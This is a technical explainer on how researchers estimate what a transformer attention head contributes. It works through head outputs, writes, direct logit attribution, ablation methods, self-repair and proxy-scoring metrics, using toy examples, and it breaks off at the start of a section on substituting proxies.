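# Estimating what a transformer attention head contributes: proxy signals and the head's true output

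## What does an attention head add to a model?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. It gathers information from earlier positions in a text and adds a vector, a list of numbers, to the model's running state at the current position. A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads. Researchers who study how models work want to know which heads matter for a given answer, and engineers want to know which ones they can leave out to make a model run faster. Both groups often estimate a head's contribution from a proxy, a quantity that is easier to compute. Common proxies are the head's attention weights, an average of the vectors it could have drawn on, the most recent of those vectors, the size of its output, and a gradient (the rate at which the answer would change if the head's output changed slightly). Judging a proxy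 requires comparing it with the head's exact contribution.

### Tokens, the residual stream and the final scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, called the embedding, which becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. These layers alternate between attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer, made up of several heads in parallel, moves information from one position to another. An MLP layer, which is a feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while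 a single head typically works in only 64 or 128.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream's vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. TransformerLens, an open-source library for recording a model's internal vectors, includes an example in *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026). A very small model with a 64-dimensional stream and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens receives the words "Why did the chicken cross the". Applying the unembedding to the stream before the first layer puts "road" at rank 4,442. The word reaches rank 78 after six layers, drops back to 387 after seven, and rises to 6 after the eighth and last.

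Because the residual stream is a sum, each head's vector adds its own contribution to the logits when the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix. Researchers call this contribution the direct effect. The same vector can also change what later layers compute.

### Queries, keys, values and the head output

Take one head and one position t, and let x_i be the (normalised) stream vector at position i. The head has three learned matrices, which turn stream vectors into a query, a key and a value:

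q_t = W_Q x_t,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

The query belongs to the current position. Every position up to and including the current one supplies a key and a value. The head compares its query with each key by a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and divides by the square root of the head's width d:

s_i = q_t · k_i / √d

The softmax function then turns these scores into attention weights:

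a_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_t))

The weights are never negative and they sum to one. With them the head averages the value vectors, and the result is the head output, written z:

z = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_t v_t

Queries and keys determine how much weight each position gets, and the values determine what information it supplies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable. The reference note *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* explains that a head can therefore attend to the right token and still write irrelevant information.

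A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, known as a convex combination. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this fact in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* to explain how a head can produce almost no output. The output can never be longer than the longest value vector, but it can be much shorter if the value vectors cancel one another or if the weight falls on vectors that are close to zero.

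The second case is common. A head's weights must sum to one, so it cannot give every position a weight of zero when nothing in the context is useful. In many trained models, much of the weight then goes to an attention sink, usually the first token, which carries little information. *SinkRouter* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that the value vectors of the beginning-of-text token, which opens a sequence in models such as Llama, were close to zero in length in every layer and far shorter than those of other tokens. A head that puts most of its weight on such a token adds almost nothing.

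### From the head output to the residual stream

The head output has only the head's own width, say 128 numbers, and the stream may have 4,096. An output matrix W_O bridges the gap. In the usual presentation the layer stacks the outputs of its H heads into one long vector and multiplies the stack by W_O. Elhage and colleagues cut W_O into H equal blocks of columns, one for each head. By the ordinary rule for multiplying matrices in blocks,

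W_O [z^1; z^2; …; z^H] = W_O^1 z^1 + W_O^2 z^2 + … + W_O^H z^H

Each term on the right, W_O^h z, is a head write, which is the head output z multiplied by the head's own block W_O^h. The attention layer's output is exactly the sum of these writes. Software computes the same vector using the stacked form because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

The block W_O^h can stretch some directions and shrink others, so a head with a long z may add only a short vector, W_O^h z, to the residual stream. Papers use the word "output" for both vectors. Elhage and colleagues use it for W_O^h z, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues use it for z, which is the vector they measure.

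Many real models add a fixed bias vector to the sum of the head outputs in each attention layer, and this bias belongs to no particular head. Elhage and colleagues leave out biases and normalisation to simplify the algebra. Some newer designs scale each head output with a gate before the heads combine, as *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes. The writes still add up exactly, but each one now contains the gated z, so measuring z before the gate may overstate the head's write. Google's Gemma 2 normalises the attention layer's whole output before adding it to the stream, according to the library's configuration file, TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/config/HookedTransformerConfig.py* (2026). The size of what one head finally adds therefore depends on what the other heads in its layer wrote.

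### The KV cache and grouped-query attention

A model generates text in two phases. During prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, and during decoding it produces one token at a time. Each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, so the keys and values of earlier tokens never change. Inference software therefore stores them in a KV cache and fetches them at every decoding step.

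This cache is large, and it grows with each token. *Virtual Head Attention* (2026) gives its size as 4 × H_kv × d bytes per token and layer, where H_kv is the number of stored key-value heads and d is the width of each head. The factor of 4 comes from storing a key and a value at two bytes per number. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128, so its cache takes 4,096 bytes per token and layer, about 131 kilobytes per token, and about 17 gigabytes for a context of 131,072 tokens. Decoding speed often depends more on moving this data out of memory than on arithmetic.

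The same model has 32 query heads in each layer. In the original design, multi-head attention, each head would have its own keys and values, and the cache above would be four times as large. Multi-query attention uses a single set of keys and values for all heads, which lowers quality somewhat. Grouped-query attention is a compromise that divides the query heads into groups, here of four, and each group shares one set. *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) reports that Ainslie and colleagues found that a modest number of groups gave quality close to multi-head attention at a speed close to multi-query attention. Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, write that most open-weight models now use grouped-query attention, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen.

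Two heads in the same group use identical value vectors. They differ in their queries, and therefore in their attention weights, and in their blocks of the output matrix. Because the heads share a cache, software can free an entry only when no head in the group needs it, and can avoid a fetch only by skipping all four heads, even if just one of them is useful.

### Why use a proxy at all?

The formulas above are exact and short, and any working model evaluates them at every step. The difficulty is in which of the computed values the software keeps and when it keeps them.

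Attention weights are the best-known proxy, but fast software does not normally return them. For a text of 8,192 tokens, one head's weights form a table of 67 million numbers. Storing the tables for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, at two bytes a number, would take about 137 gigabytes. The algorithm in *FlashAttention* (2022) avoids this by splitting the queries, keys and values into blocks. It computes the scores for one block at a time in the processor's small on-chip memory and keeps only the partial output and the running totals that the softmax needs. *GatedFWA* (2025) calls FlashAttention the default in modern language-model software. PyTorch's documentation recommends turning off the returned weights in its attention module for the best performance, and Hugging Face's *Attention backends* treats them as an optional return value.

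These fast routines return z, so finding the length of the head output takes little extra computation once attention has run. Getting the weights requires a slower routine or a second computation, which weakens the case for using them as an easy substitute for the head output.

A separate obstacle is that an engineer who wants to skip a head to save computation has to decide before the head runs, when its attention weights and output do not yet exist. Liu and colleagues designed SinkRouter to skip heads whose weight goes mostly to the sink. Because the weight on the first token is not known in advance, SinkRouter measures how closely the current queries align with that token's key. If the average over a group exceeds a threshold, it leaves that group's cache unread and replaces the head outputs with zeros. This doubled decoding speed with a context of 512,000 tokens. Deleting cache entries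 is harder still, because it requires guessing which entries will matter to queries the model has not yet produced.

Researchers who study a model after the fact have more time, but they run into memory and computing limits. The write has the full width of the stream, which makes it 32 times as long as the head output in Llama-3.1-8B. Keeping every head's write for 8,192 tokens would take about 69 gigabytes, against roughly 2 for the head outputs. TransformerLens leaves the separate calculation of writes off by default, with the remark that it "can be very memory intensive for large models". (One can store z and multiply by the block later, which is how the library reconstructs the writes on request.)

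To find out how a model's answer depends on each head, researchers use ablation, in which they replace a head's output, for instance with zero, and measure the change in the model's behaviour. Even a complete set of writes would not show this dependence. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues hold that verifying that a head is inactive requires such a test. Testing the 1,024 heads one by one takes 1,024 extra runs for each batch of text, and testing every pair would take more than half a million. Go and Park make a related criticism of methods that profile a model's heads in advance, which take a lot of work and have to start again for each new model.

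### A toy head

A two-dimensional head attending to four tokens is small enough to work out by hand. The first token is the attention sink and the fourth is the most recent. Two queries, A and B, share the same value vectors but produce separate sets of attention weights.

| Token | Value vector | Weight, query A | Weight, query B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sink) | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 2 | (4, 0) | 0.7 | 0.01 |
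| 3 | (0, 2) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 (most recent) | (0, -1) | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Scores of 0, 1.95, 0 and 0 before the softmax give the weights of query A, and scores of 4.57, 0, 0 and 0 give those of query B. The head outputs follow from the weighted sum:

Query A: z = 0.1 (0.1, 0) + 0.7 (4, 0) + 0.1 (0, 2) + 0.1 (0, -1) = (2.81, 0.1)

Query B: z = 0.97 (0.1, 0) + 0.01 (4, 0) + 0.01 (0, 2) + 0.01 (0, -1) = (0.137, 0.01)

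Under query A, the head retrieves a slightly diluted version of the second token's content. Under query B, it adds almost nothing, and most of its output comes from the sink, which contributes 0.097 of the 0.137 in the first dimension.

Query B is a simplified version of a pattern seen in real heads. Liu and colleagues recorded attention in Llama-3.1-8B on 500 samples from LongBench, a set of long-text tasks. Where a head gave the first token a weight of about 0.8, the largest weight on any other token was below 0.02, or about a fiftieth as much. In the toy head the ratio is 97 to 1. A real head also spreads the remaining weight over thousands of tokens, while the toy head spreads it over three.

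The two outputs differ in length by a factor of about 20, and only the query has changed. An estimate that uses only the four value vectors is the same for both.

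## What is a head's true contribution?

The toy head's output shrinks by a factor of 20 from its first query to its second. Whether its contribution shrinks as much depends on where one measures it. Researchers treat four quantities as a head's true contribution: the head output z, the head write W_O^h z, the direct effect of that write on a token's logit, and the total effect, which is the change in the model's answer when they remove the head. A proxy can estimate one of these well and another badly.

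To see the difference, suppose the toy head's output block turns z = (z_1, z_2) into the three-dimensional write (0.1 z_1, 3 z_2, 0). The final normalisation divides the stream by 2, and a token P has the unembedding vector (1, 1, 0). A later layer cancels 70% of the write's direct effect.

| Quantity | Formula | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the head output | ‖z‖ | 2.81 | 0.137 |
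| Length of the head write | ‖W_O^h z‖ | 0.411 | 0.033 |
| Direct effect on token P | (1, 1, 0) · W_O^h z / 2 | 0.291 | 0.022 |
| Total effect on token P | 30% of the direct effect | 0.087 | 0.007 |

Under query A, z lies almost entirely in its first dimension. The block shrinks that dimension tenfold, so the write is far shorter than z. The same write has a direct effect of only -0.01 on a second token, whose unembedding vector is (1, -1, 0).

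### Before or after the output matrix

Researchers who study circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together, measure the write. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measure z instead. They point out that the model sums all the writes in a layer before adding them to the stream, so the output matrix can make two heads cancel each other. The researchers did not want a measure of one head to depend on parameters that mix the heads. They add that the choice does not change the effect of switching a head off, because a z of zero gives a write of zero.

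The choice between measuring z and measuring the write affects which heads are switched off. The researchers scored each head by the average length of its vector relative to the other heads in its layer. They then zeroed the lowest-scoring heads and recorded how many they could zero while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, within 1% of the original. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they could zero 10.97% of heads when they measured z and 9.88% when they measured the write. The figures were 7.29% and 5.95% in Qwen2.5-3B, but in Qwen2.5-7B measuring the write let them zero more heads, 9.04% compared with 7.54%. The averages, 8.60% for z and 8.29% for the write, are close, and three models are too few to show which measure is better.

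Their argument about cancellation is weaker than the experiment. Two writes that cancel do so whichever vector one measures, and measuring z only hides it. There is also an algebraic reason to prefer the write. If one doubles a head's value matrix and halves its output block, the model makes exactly the same predictions and the write is unchanged, but z is twice as long. The length of z thus depends partly on an arbitrary split between two matrices. (Dividing by the layer's average does not help if the split differs from head to head.)

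Still, z is the natural quantity to compare with an average of value vectors or with the latest value vector, since all of them are in the same space. An error e in the estimate of z becomes an error W_O^h e in the residual stream.

The vector a head writes to the residual stream doesn't show what happens to it afterwards. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions. Their average cosine similarity was about -0.2, where -1 would mean exactly opposite and 0 unrelated. If two layers write vectors of equal length, a similarity of -0.2 means the second undoes a fifth of the first.

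The pattern is absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. It develops during training, as OLMo 7B did not show it at 5% of training but had begun to at 21%. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. These measurements show that the next layer may partly remove a large output, but they concern whole layers, so they do not show how much of any single head's output survives.

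### The direct effect on a logit

Direct logit attribution measures how far a write pushes the score of a particular token. Let r be the stream vector at the last position after the last layer, with n entries. Most recent models then apply RMS normalisation, which divides r by its root mean square

S = √((r_1² + … + r_n²) / n)

and multiplies each entry by a learned gain g_j. If u_t is the unembedding vector of token t, and w_t is u_t with each entry multiplied by the matching gain, then

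logit_t = w_t · r / S

Because r is a sum in which the head's write is one term, the logit is a sum too, and the head's term in it is its direct effect:

DE_t = w_t · (W_O^h z) / S

Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the entries. This subtraction is linear, so we can absorb it into w_t. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers either subtract the average logit or compare two tokens by replacing w_t with the difference between their vectors.

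For the run that produced r, this decomposition is exact. But S depends on every component's output, including the head's own. The usual practice is to freeze S at its value in the original run, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out what this misses. Take a head in the last layer of a model with nothing after it but the final normalisation. If replacing the head's output changes the scale from S to S′, the logit changes by

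Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. Suppose the logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5, and taking the head away shrinks the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then falls by 0.51 and rises by 0.30, for a net loss of 0.21. With a direct effect of 0.2, the logit rises by about 0.1, and a head that was helping seems to have been doing harm. Rushing and Nanda saw this happen in Pythia-160M, a small open model, when they set a last-layer head to zero.

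Freezing the scale excludes other components' contributions from the head's estimate. It also makes the direct effects additive, so researchers can compare heads. However, the result no longer predicts what would happen without the head.

A proposal called "landed writes" applies the scale at every normalisation in the model as well as the last one. It divides each write by the scale of the normalisation that reads it and multiplies it by the gains:

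landed write = g × (W_O^h z) / S, entry by entry

In Mistral 7B, the resulting factor averaged 176 for attention writes in layer 2 and 5.8 in layer 31. The factor shows how large a write is in the input to the next component, which its raw length does not. The model adds the unscaled write to the stream and every later layer normalises the stream again, so these averages don't imply that a layer-2 write has 30 times the effect of a layer-31 write on the answer. Only the final normalisation matters for the direct effect. Its scale and gains are the same for all writes at a position, and the formula for DE_t already includes both.

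### Logits add up, probabilities do not

Some researchers convert a head's output into a probability by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and applying the softmax, as if that output were the whole residual stream. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, object that this probability differs from the change in the model's probability when the head is removed. The softmax is not additive, so the head's probability and the probability from the rest of the stream do not add up to the model's probability.

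A head's effect on the output probabilities depends on the rest of the residual stream. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and a head raises the right token's logit by 1 relative to the wrong one. If the rest of the stream gives both tokens equal logits, the head raises the right token's probability from 0.50 to 0.73. If the rest of the stream already puts the right token's logit 4 higher, the head raises its probability from 0.982 to 0.993. Converting the head's write to probabilities on its own gives 0.73 in both cases.

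Li and colleagues also apply the objection to raw logits, which goes too far because logits do add up once the scale is frozen. The argument establishes only that a contribution to a logit is not a contribution to a probability, which depends on what the other components have written.

Their alternative takes the stream h just after the head's own attention layer and computes

(p_t(h) − p_t(h − W_O^h z)) / p_t(h)

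where p_t is the probability of token t if the model stopped there. They compared methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using sets of ten prompts from a task that requires many reasoning steps. The raw logit picked out heads mostly in the first layer, and the probability of the write alone picked out the last two layers. Their score found heads mostly in layers 20 to 26, where the predicted token climbs from below rank 10,000 into the top ten. They count this match in the score's favour, though the ranks come from the same early reading of the stream, so it is not an independent check. The score also stops short of the head's full influence because it does not rerun the later layers.

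A head's indirect influence can be large even when it has almost no direct effect on the logits. The next token's logits come from the last position only, so what a head writes at an earlier position affects them only if later heads read it. Li and colleagues found heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that indirectly push the model towards wrong reasoning steps, and listed eight, all in the first four of 28 layers. Switching off a suitable one at the steps where the model went wrong raised average accuracy on seven reasoning tasks from 41.7% to 61.3%, assuming perfect knowledge of where the errors are. With an automatic detector, the gain was 6.8 points.

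### The total effect depends on the replacement

Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, separates the two routes in a line of algebra. If a is the head's write, R(a) is everything the later computation adds, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, then, leaving normalisation aside,

logits = W_U a + W_U R(a)

Wendler calls the first term the direct effect and the second the indirect effect. Most of R(a) would be there without the head, however. The change caused by setting the write to zero is

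W_U a + W_U (R(a) − R(0))

and the second part of this is what the head really brings about through later layers. Finding R(0) means running the model again with the head removed. (Gradient methods try to estimate the result without the extra run.)

To remove a head from a transformer, an experimenter has to replace its output with something else. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces its use on heads to Michel and colleagues, who tested all 144 heads of the language model BERT this way in 2019. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on another randomly chosen text.

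*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses "mean ablation" in a second sense, for forcing the head to attend equally to every position up to the current one. The head then outputs the average of the value vectors in the current text, which is the mean-value proxy. For the toy head, this average is (1.025, 0.25) under both queries.

Zero ablation removes a head's whole output, while mean ablation in the usual sense removes only the variation around the mean. The mean is a constant, so it acts like a bias on the later layers. If queries A and B are equally common, the toy head's average output is (1.47, 0.06). Under query A, zero ablation moves the output by 2.81 and mean ablation moves it by 1.34. Under query B, where the head outputs almost nothing, zero ablation moves the output by only 0.14. Mean ablation is supposed to be the gentler method, but it still moves the output by 1.34, almost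 ten times as far.

An experiment on the small model Gemma-2-2B shows how much the choice of measure can matter. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each stream vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary, in this case one of about 16,000. One feature became active at the second occurrence of a repeated word. The researcher looked for the head responsible for it, using 2,000 sequences in which a pair of tokens A B is followed by another A.

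| Head in layer 12 | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | -57% | +7% |
| 0 | -19% | +4% |
| 6 | -12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

The zero-ablation result supports the claim that head 3 drives the feature, but the mean-ablation result does not. Mean ablation doesn't rule the claim out either, because the researcher averaged the head's output over the same sequences, all of which contain a repeat. If the head writes much the same "repeat" signal each time, the average contains that signal and the ablation leaves it in place. An average over ordinary text would be a better test. Zeroing one head also rescales what the other heads in its layer write, because of Gemma 2's extra normalisation, and the experiment does not separate this effect from the loss of the head. The experiment covers only one layer of one model and does not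 include resample ablation.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared the methods on more components. They distinguish two ways in which a replacement does damage. It deletes information about the input, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. It may also "spoof" the later layers by feeding them false information, or a combination of signals they never met in training. To keep spoofing low they search for the constant vector that does the least harm:

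a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss of the ablated model

The loss here measures how much the ablated model's predictions differ from the full model's. Li and Janson call the method optimal ablation. They tested it on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". This task, indirect object identification, is a standard test case because researchers have mapped the heads involved.

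| Ablation | What replaces the output | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | Average over the task's texts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | Output on a random text from the task | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | The least harmful constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | Output on the same sentence with other names | 88.9% | 1 |

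For the median head or MLP layer, zeroing did about nine times as much damage as the best constant, resampling nearly six times and mean ablation three times. These ratios compare each method with the optimum, and dividing them does not show how much zeroing and mean ablation differ on a given head. The correlations are more worrying for anyone who wants only a ranking, because zeroing ranked the components noticeably differently from counterfactual ablation, which changes only the names in the sentence.

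Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond what the best constant causes to spoofing, since a constant carries no information about the particular input. This follows from their definition of importance, but under that definition, a head that writes the same useful vector on every sentence of a task counts as unimportant for that task, because the best constant reproduces the vector. Optimal ablation is therefore best read as a lower bound on the head's contribution. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes optimal ablation as an option in circuit searches. Its version starts from the mean and adjusts the vector for up to 1,000 training steps.

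Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give another reason to distrust zero. They study models that judge statements true or false, and they place any replacement value v for a neuron on a scale

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's values on a statement and on its opposite, and Δ is the opposite's value minus the statement's own. A λ of 1 is the normal run, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and -1 swaps the two. Suppose a neuron takes the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Zeroing the neuron gives λ = -2 on the true statement, which is well past a full swap, and λ = 2 on the false one, which is twice the normal signal. Both statements now look more false than any real false statement, so zeroing has not removed the signal in the sense the experimenter intended. Mean ablation gives a λ near 0 on average,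 but not for each pair.

### Self-repair

Removing a head often changes the answer less than its direct effect predicts, because later components change what they write. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, called this self-repair and described two mechanisms with a toy model. A component passes on an input, x = u, and a later function f adds to it:

y = x + f(x, u)

With erasure, f = −x. The later component cancels the earlier one, so y is 0 whether or not the earlier one is present. With self-repair proper, f is 0 when x works and u when x fails, so y is always u. In both cases x has a direct effect of u and a total effect of zero. The difference shows only in the normal run, where the erasing component outputs −u and the backup outputs 0.

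Rushing and Nanda measured the phenomenon on ordinary text. They resampled every head of Pythia-1B in turn over a million tokens and defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Many heads showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted the effect of removing them.

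Part of the repair came from the rescaling described above. In one head of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, the final scale shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zeroing. Across models, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. Another part came from a few neurons in the last MLP layer that had been cancelling the head's output and stopped when that output was removed, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. In Llama-7B, where that layer has 11,008 neurons, the most active of the cancelling neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

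*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured more precisely which heads do the repairing, again using GPT-2 small and the task with the two names. Removing the three "name mover" heads, which write the correct name, reduces that name's lead over the other only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. At the same time, the combined direct effect of eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups is responsible for part of the repair.

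Measuring one head at a time in the intact model cannot identify a perfect backup, because a perfect backup looks the same as a head that does nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore score a head by how much the effect of removing it grows after the name movers are removed. This score ranked a backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for removing single heads from the intact model (guessing would give 50%). With the normalisation scales frozen, the 94% figure rose to 98%, so rescaling does not explain the backups.

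Ahmad and colleagues doubt that backups wait in reserve. In each of four models, they found one or two neurons that carry more than half of the true-or-false signal, and varied that signal in steps. The contribution E of a later component mostly followed a straight line,

E = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal and γ is the strength of the link. Of 81 later components, 68 had a link clearly different from zero, and in 52 of these γ was negative, meaning that the component pushes against the signal. It does so in the normal run too. Weakening the signal weakens the push, which from outside looks like a repair. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and -1 also predicted the half steps in between, to within a median error of 9% of a component's range.

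On this account, the backup heads in GPT-2 small perform erasure. Seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in that model followed the line, all with a negative γ. Gong and colleagues call the same kind of head dormant, but their data fit the rival account, standing opposition, reasonably well. The backups already contribute 0.57 before anything is removed, and they contribute more as one, two and then three name movers are removed. The corrections between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues found also occur in ordinary runs. The evidence leans towards standing opposition, though Ahmad and colleagues tested their law mainly on a single true-or-false task, and three of the ten heads did not follow it.

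The two groups' results on normalisation also differ from Rushing and Nanda's. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation. The difference probably comes from the interventions. Swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, but removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream usually does.

Heads' total effects, unlike their direct effects, do not add up. In the simplest case, which Kadem and Zheng describe, two heads do the same job, so removing either one changes little but removing both changes a lot. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A head's total effect therefore depends partly on which other heads are still running.

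## How is a proxy scored against the truth?

A proxy can be used to replace a head's output or to rank heads, and these uses need different kinds of accuracy. Replacing the output with an average of value vectors requires a vector close to z at every position. Ranking heads, for example to choose ten to study, requires only a number for each head that puts them in the right order, so a proxy that gives exactly half of every head's true length still ranks them perfectly. A proxy accurate to within 5% can reproduce every head well but misorder heads whose true contributions differ by 1%.

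### Cosine, size ratio and relative error

Let p be the proxy and z the true head output. Three measures compare them at a single position:

cosine = p · z / (‖p‖ ‖z‖)

size ratio = ‖p‖ / ‖z‖

relative error = ‖p − z‖ / ‖z‖

The cosine compares only the directions of the proxy and the true output, and the size ratio compares only their lengths. The relative error reflects mistakes in both direction and length. A proxy made of zeros has a relative error of exactly 1, so a proxy with a larger error is, by this measure, worse than leaving the head out.

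For the toy head, the mean-value proxy, (1.025, 0.25), and the latest value vector, (0, -1), score as follows.

| Proxy | Query | Cosine | Size ratio | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value | A | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Mean value | B | 0.99 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Latest value | A | -0.04 | 0.36 | 1.07 |
| Latest value | B | -0.07 | 7.3 | 7.4 |

The mean-value proxy has a very high cosine similarity with the true output for both queries, slightly higher for B. This is because the second token's value vector, (4, 0), is so long that both the plain average and the true outputs point mostly along the first dimension. But cosine doesn't measure length, and under query B the proxy is almost eight times too long, so an estimate of all zeros would be much better.

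The three measures are linked by

relative error² = 1 + ratio² − 2 × ratio × cosine

For a given cosine c, the relative error is smallest when the size ratio equals c, where it is √(1 − c²). Even with the best rescaling, the relative error is at least about 0.20 for a cosine of 0.98 and about 0.44 for a cosine of 0.9.

One proxy can also have a better cosine than another but a larger error. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, replaced each head's attention weights with the average attention that one type of token pays to another. They ran the simplified model through all its layers and compared its vector for each token type with the true average. They measured error relative to the distance from the centre of all the vectors, so always guessing the centre gives an error of 1. In GPT-2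 the cosine averaged 0.91 and the relative error 0.43. They also tried cruder substitutes. In Qwen-3-14B, running each token without its context gave a better cosine than giving every token the same attention pattern (0.52 against 0.43), but a larger error (1.18 against 0.95).

*POEM* (Wu, Dang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up prefill by skipping blocks of tokens, and estimates with little compute what each block would add to a head's output. The median cosine similarity between the estimated and true contributions exceeds 0.9 in 31 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers warn that high cosine similarity doesn't limit the error in magnitude or guarantee that the estimates rank the blocks correctly.

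All these scores also depend on whether one measures before or after the output matrix. The output block used earlier turns (z_1, z_2) into (0.1 z_1, 3 z_2, 0). Under query A, the mean-value proxy is 0.38 times as long as z before the block, but the write it produces is 1.8 times as long as the true one. The cosine falls from 0.98 to 0.82 and the relative error rises from 0.64 to 1.18, because the block magnifies the dimension in which the proxy is proportionally least accurate. *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026), which tests a more efficient form of attention, reports the error both before and after the matrix. Like many papers, it squares the relative error, which would turn the toy head's 0.64 into 0.41.

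### Scores over many positions

A head produces an output at every position, and the way a researcher combines the positions can change the overall score. The toy head's two cosines average 0.98. Wu and colleagues instead add up the dot products and the squared lengths over all positions before dividing. This pooled cosine is only 0.73 for the toy head, because the proxy is too short under one query and too long under the other, and no single rescaling corrects both. When Wu and colleagues estimated each head's whole output in Llama-3.1-8B, the median pooled cosine in each layer was between 0.40 and 0.87, and some heads had negative values. At a pooled cosine of 0.40, the best constant rescaling still leaves a relative error of 0.92.

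Explained variance is another summary over positions:

explained variance = 1 − (sum of ‖p − z‖²) / (sum of ‖z − z̄‖²)

Here z̄ is the average of the true outputs. A perfect proxy scores 1, and a proxy that always outputs z̄ scores 0. The score can be negative because the error can exceed the total variance, as *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out. If queries A and B are equally common, the mean-value proxy scores -0.13. It has the same value for both queries, so it captures none of the variation, and that value fits the true outputs worse than z̄ does. Some researchers don't subtract z̄, and *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) acknowledges that it omits this step. Without the subtraction, the same proxy scores 0.49.

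A few very long vectors can dominate the score. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied networks that reconstruct the residual stream of Qwen-2.5-7B. Their reconstructions explained 99.96% of the variance, yet they missed 33% of the variance outside one dominant direction. If w is the share of the variance along that direction, then

total unexplained = w × (unexplained along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

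In this model, only about 0.11% of the variance lay outside the dominant direction, so missing a third of it meant missing only 0.04% of the total. The measurements are of stream vectors, but the same arithmetic applies to head outputs wherever one direction dominates. Delisle and Tan score the remaining directions separately. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* excludes tokens whose squared length is more than 20 times the median.

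A shared direction also inflates cosines. Basavaraj and Kumar (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, compared head outputs in GPT-2 with the value vector at the current position and found an average cosine of 0.48. The cosine was still 0.30 when they used the value vector from a randomly chosen earlier position in the same text. Across nine models, this baseline accounted for 48% to 63% of the raw cosine. A cosine of 0.48 is therefore only modest evidence that the output resembles the current position's value vector in particular. The baseline also changes with text length, so cosines from texts of different lengths are hard to compare.

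### Substituting the proxy into the model

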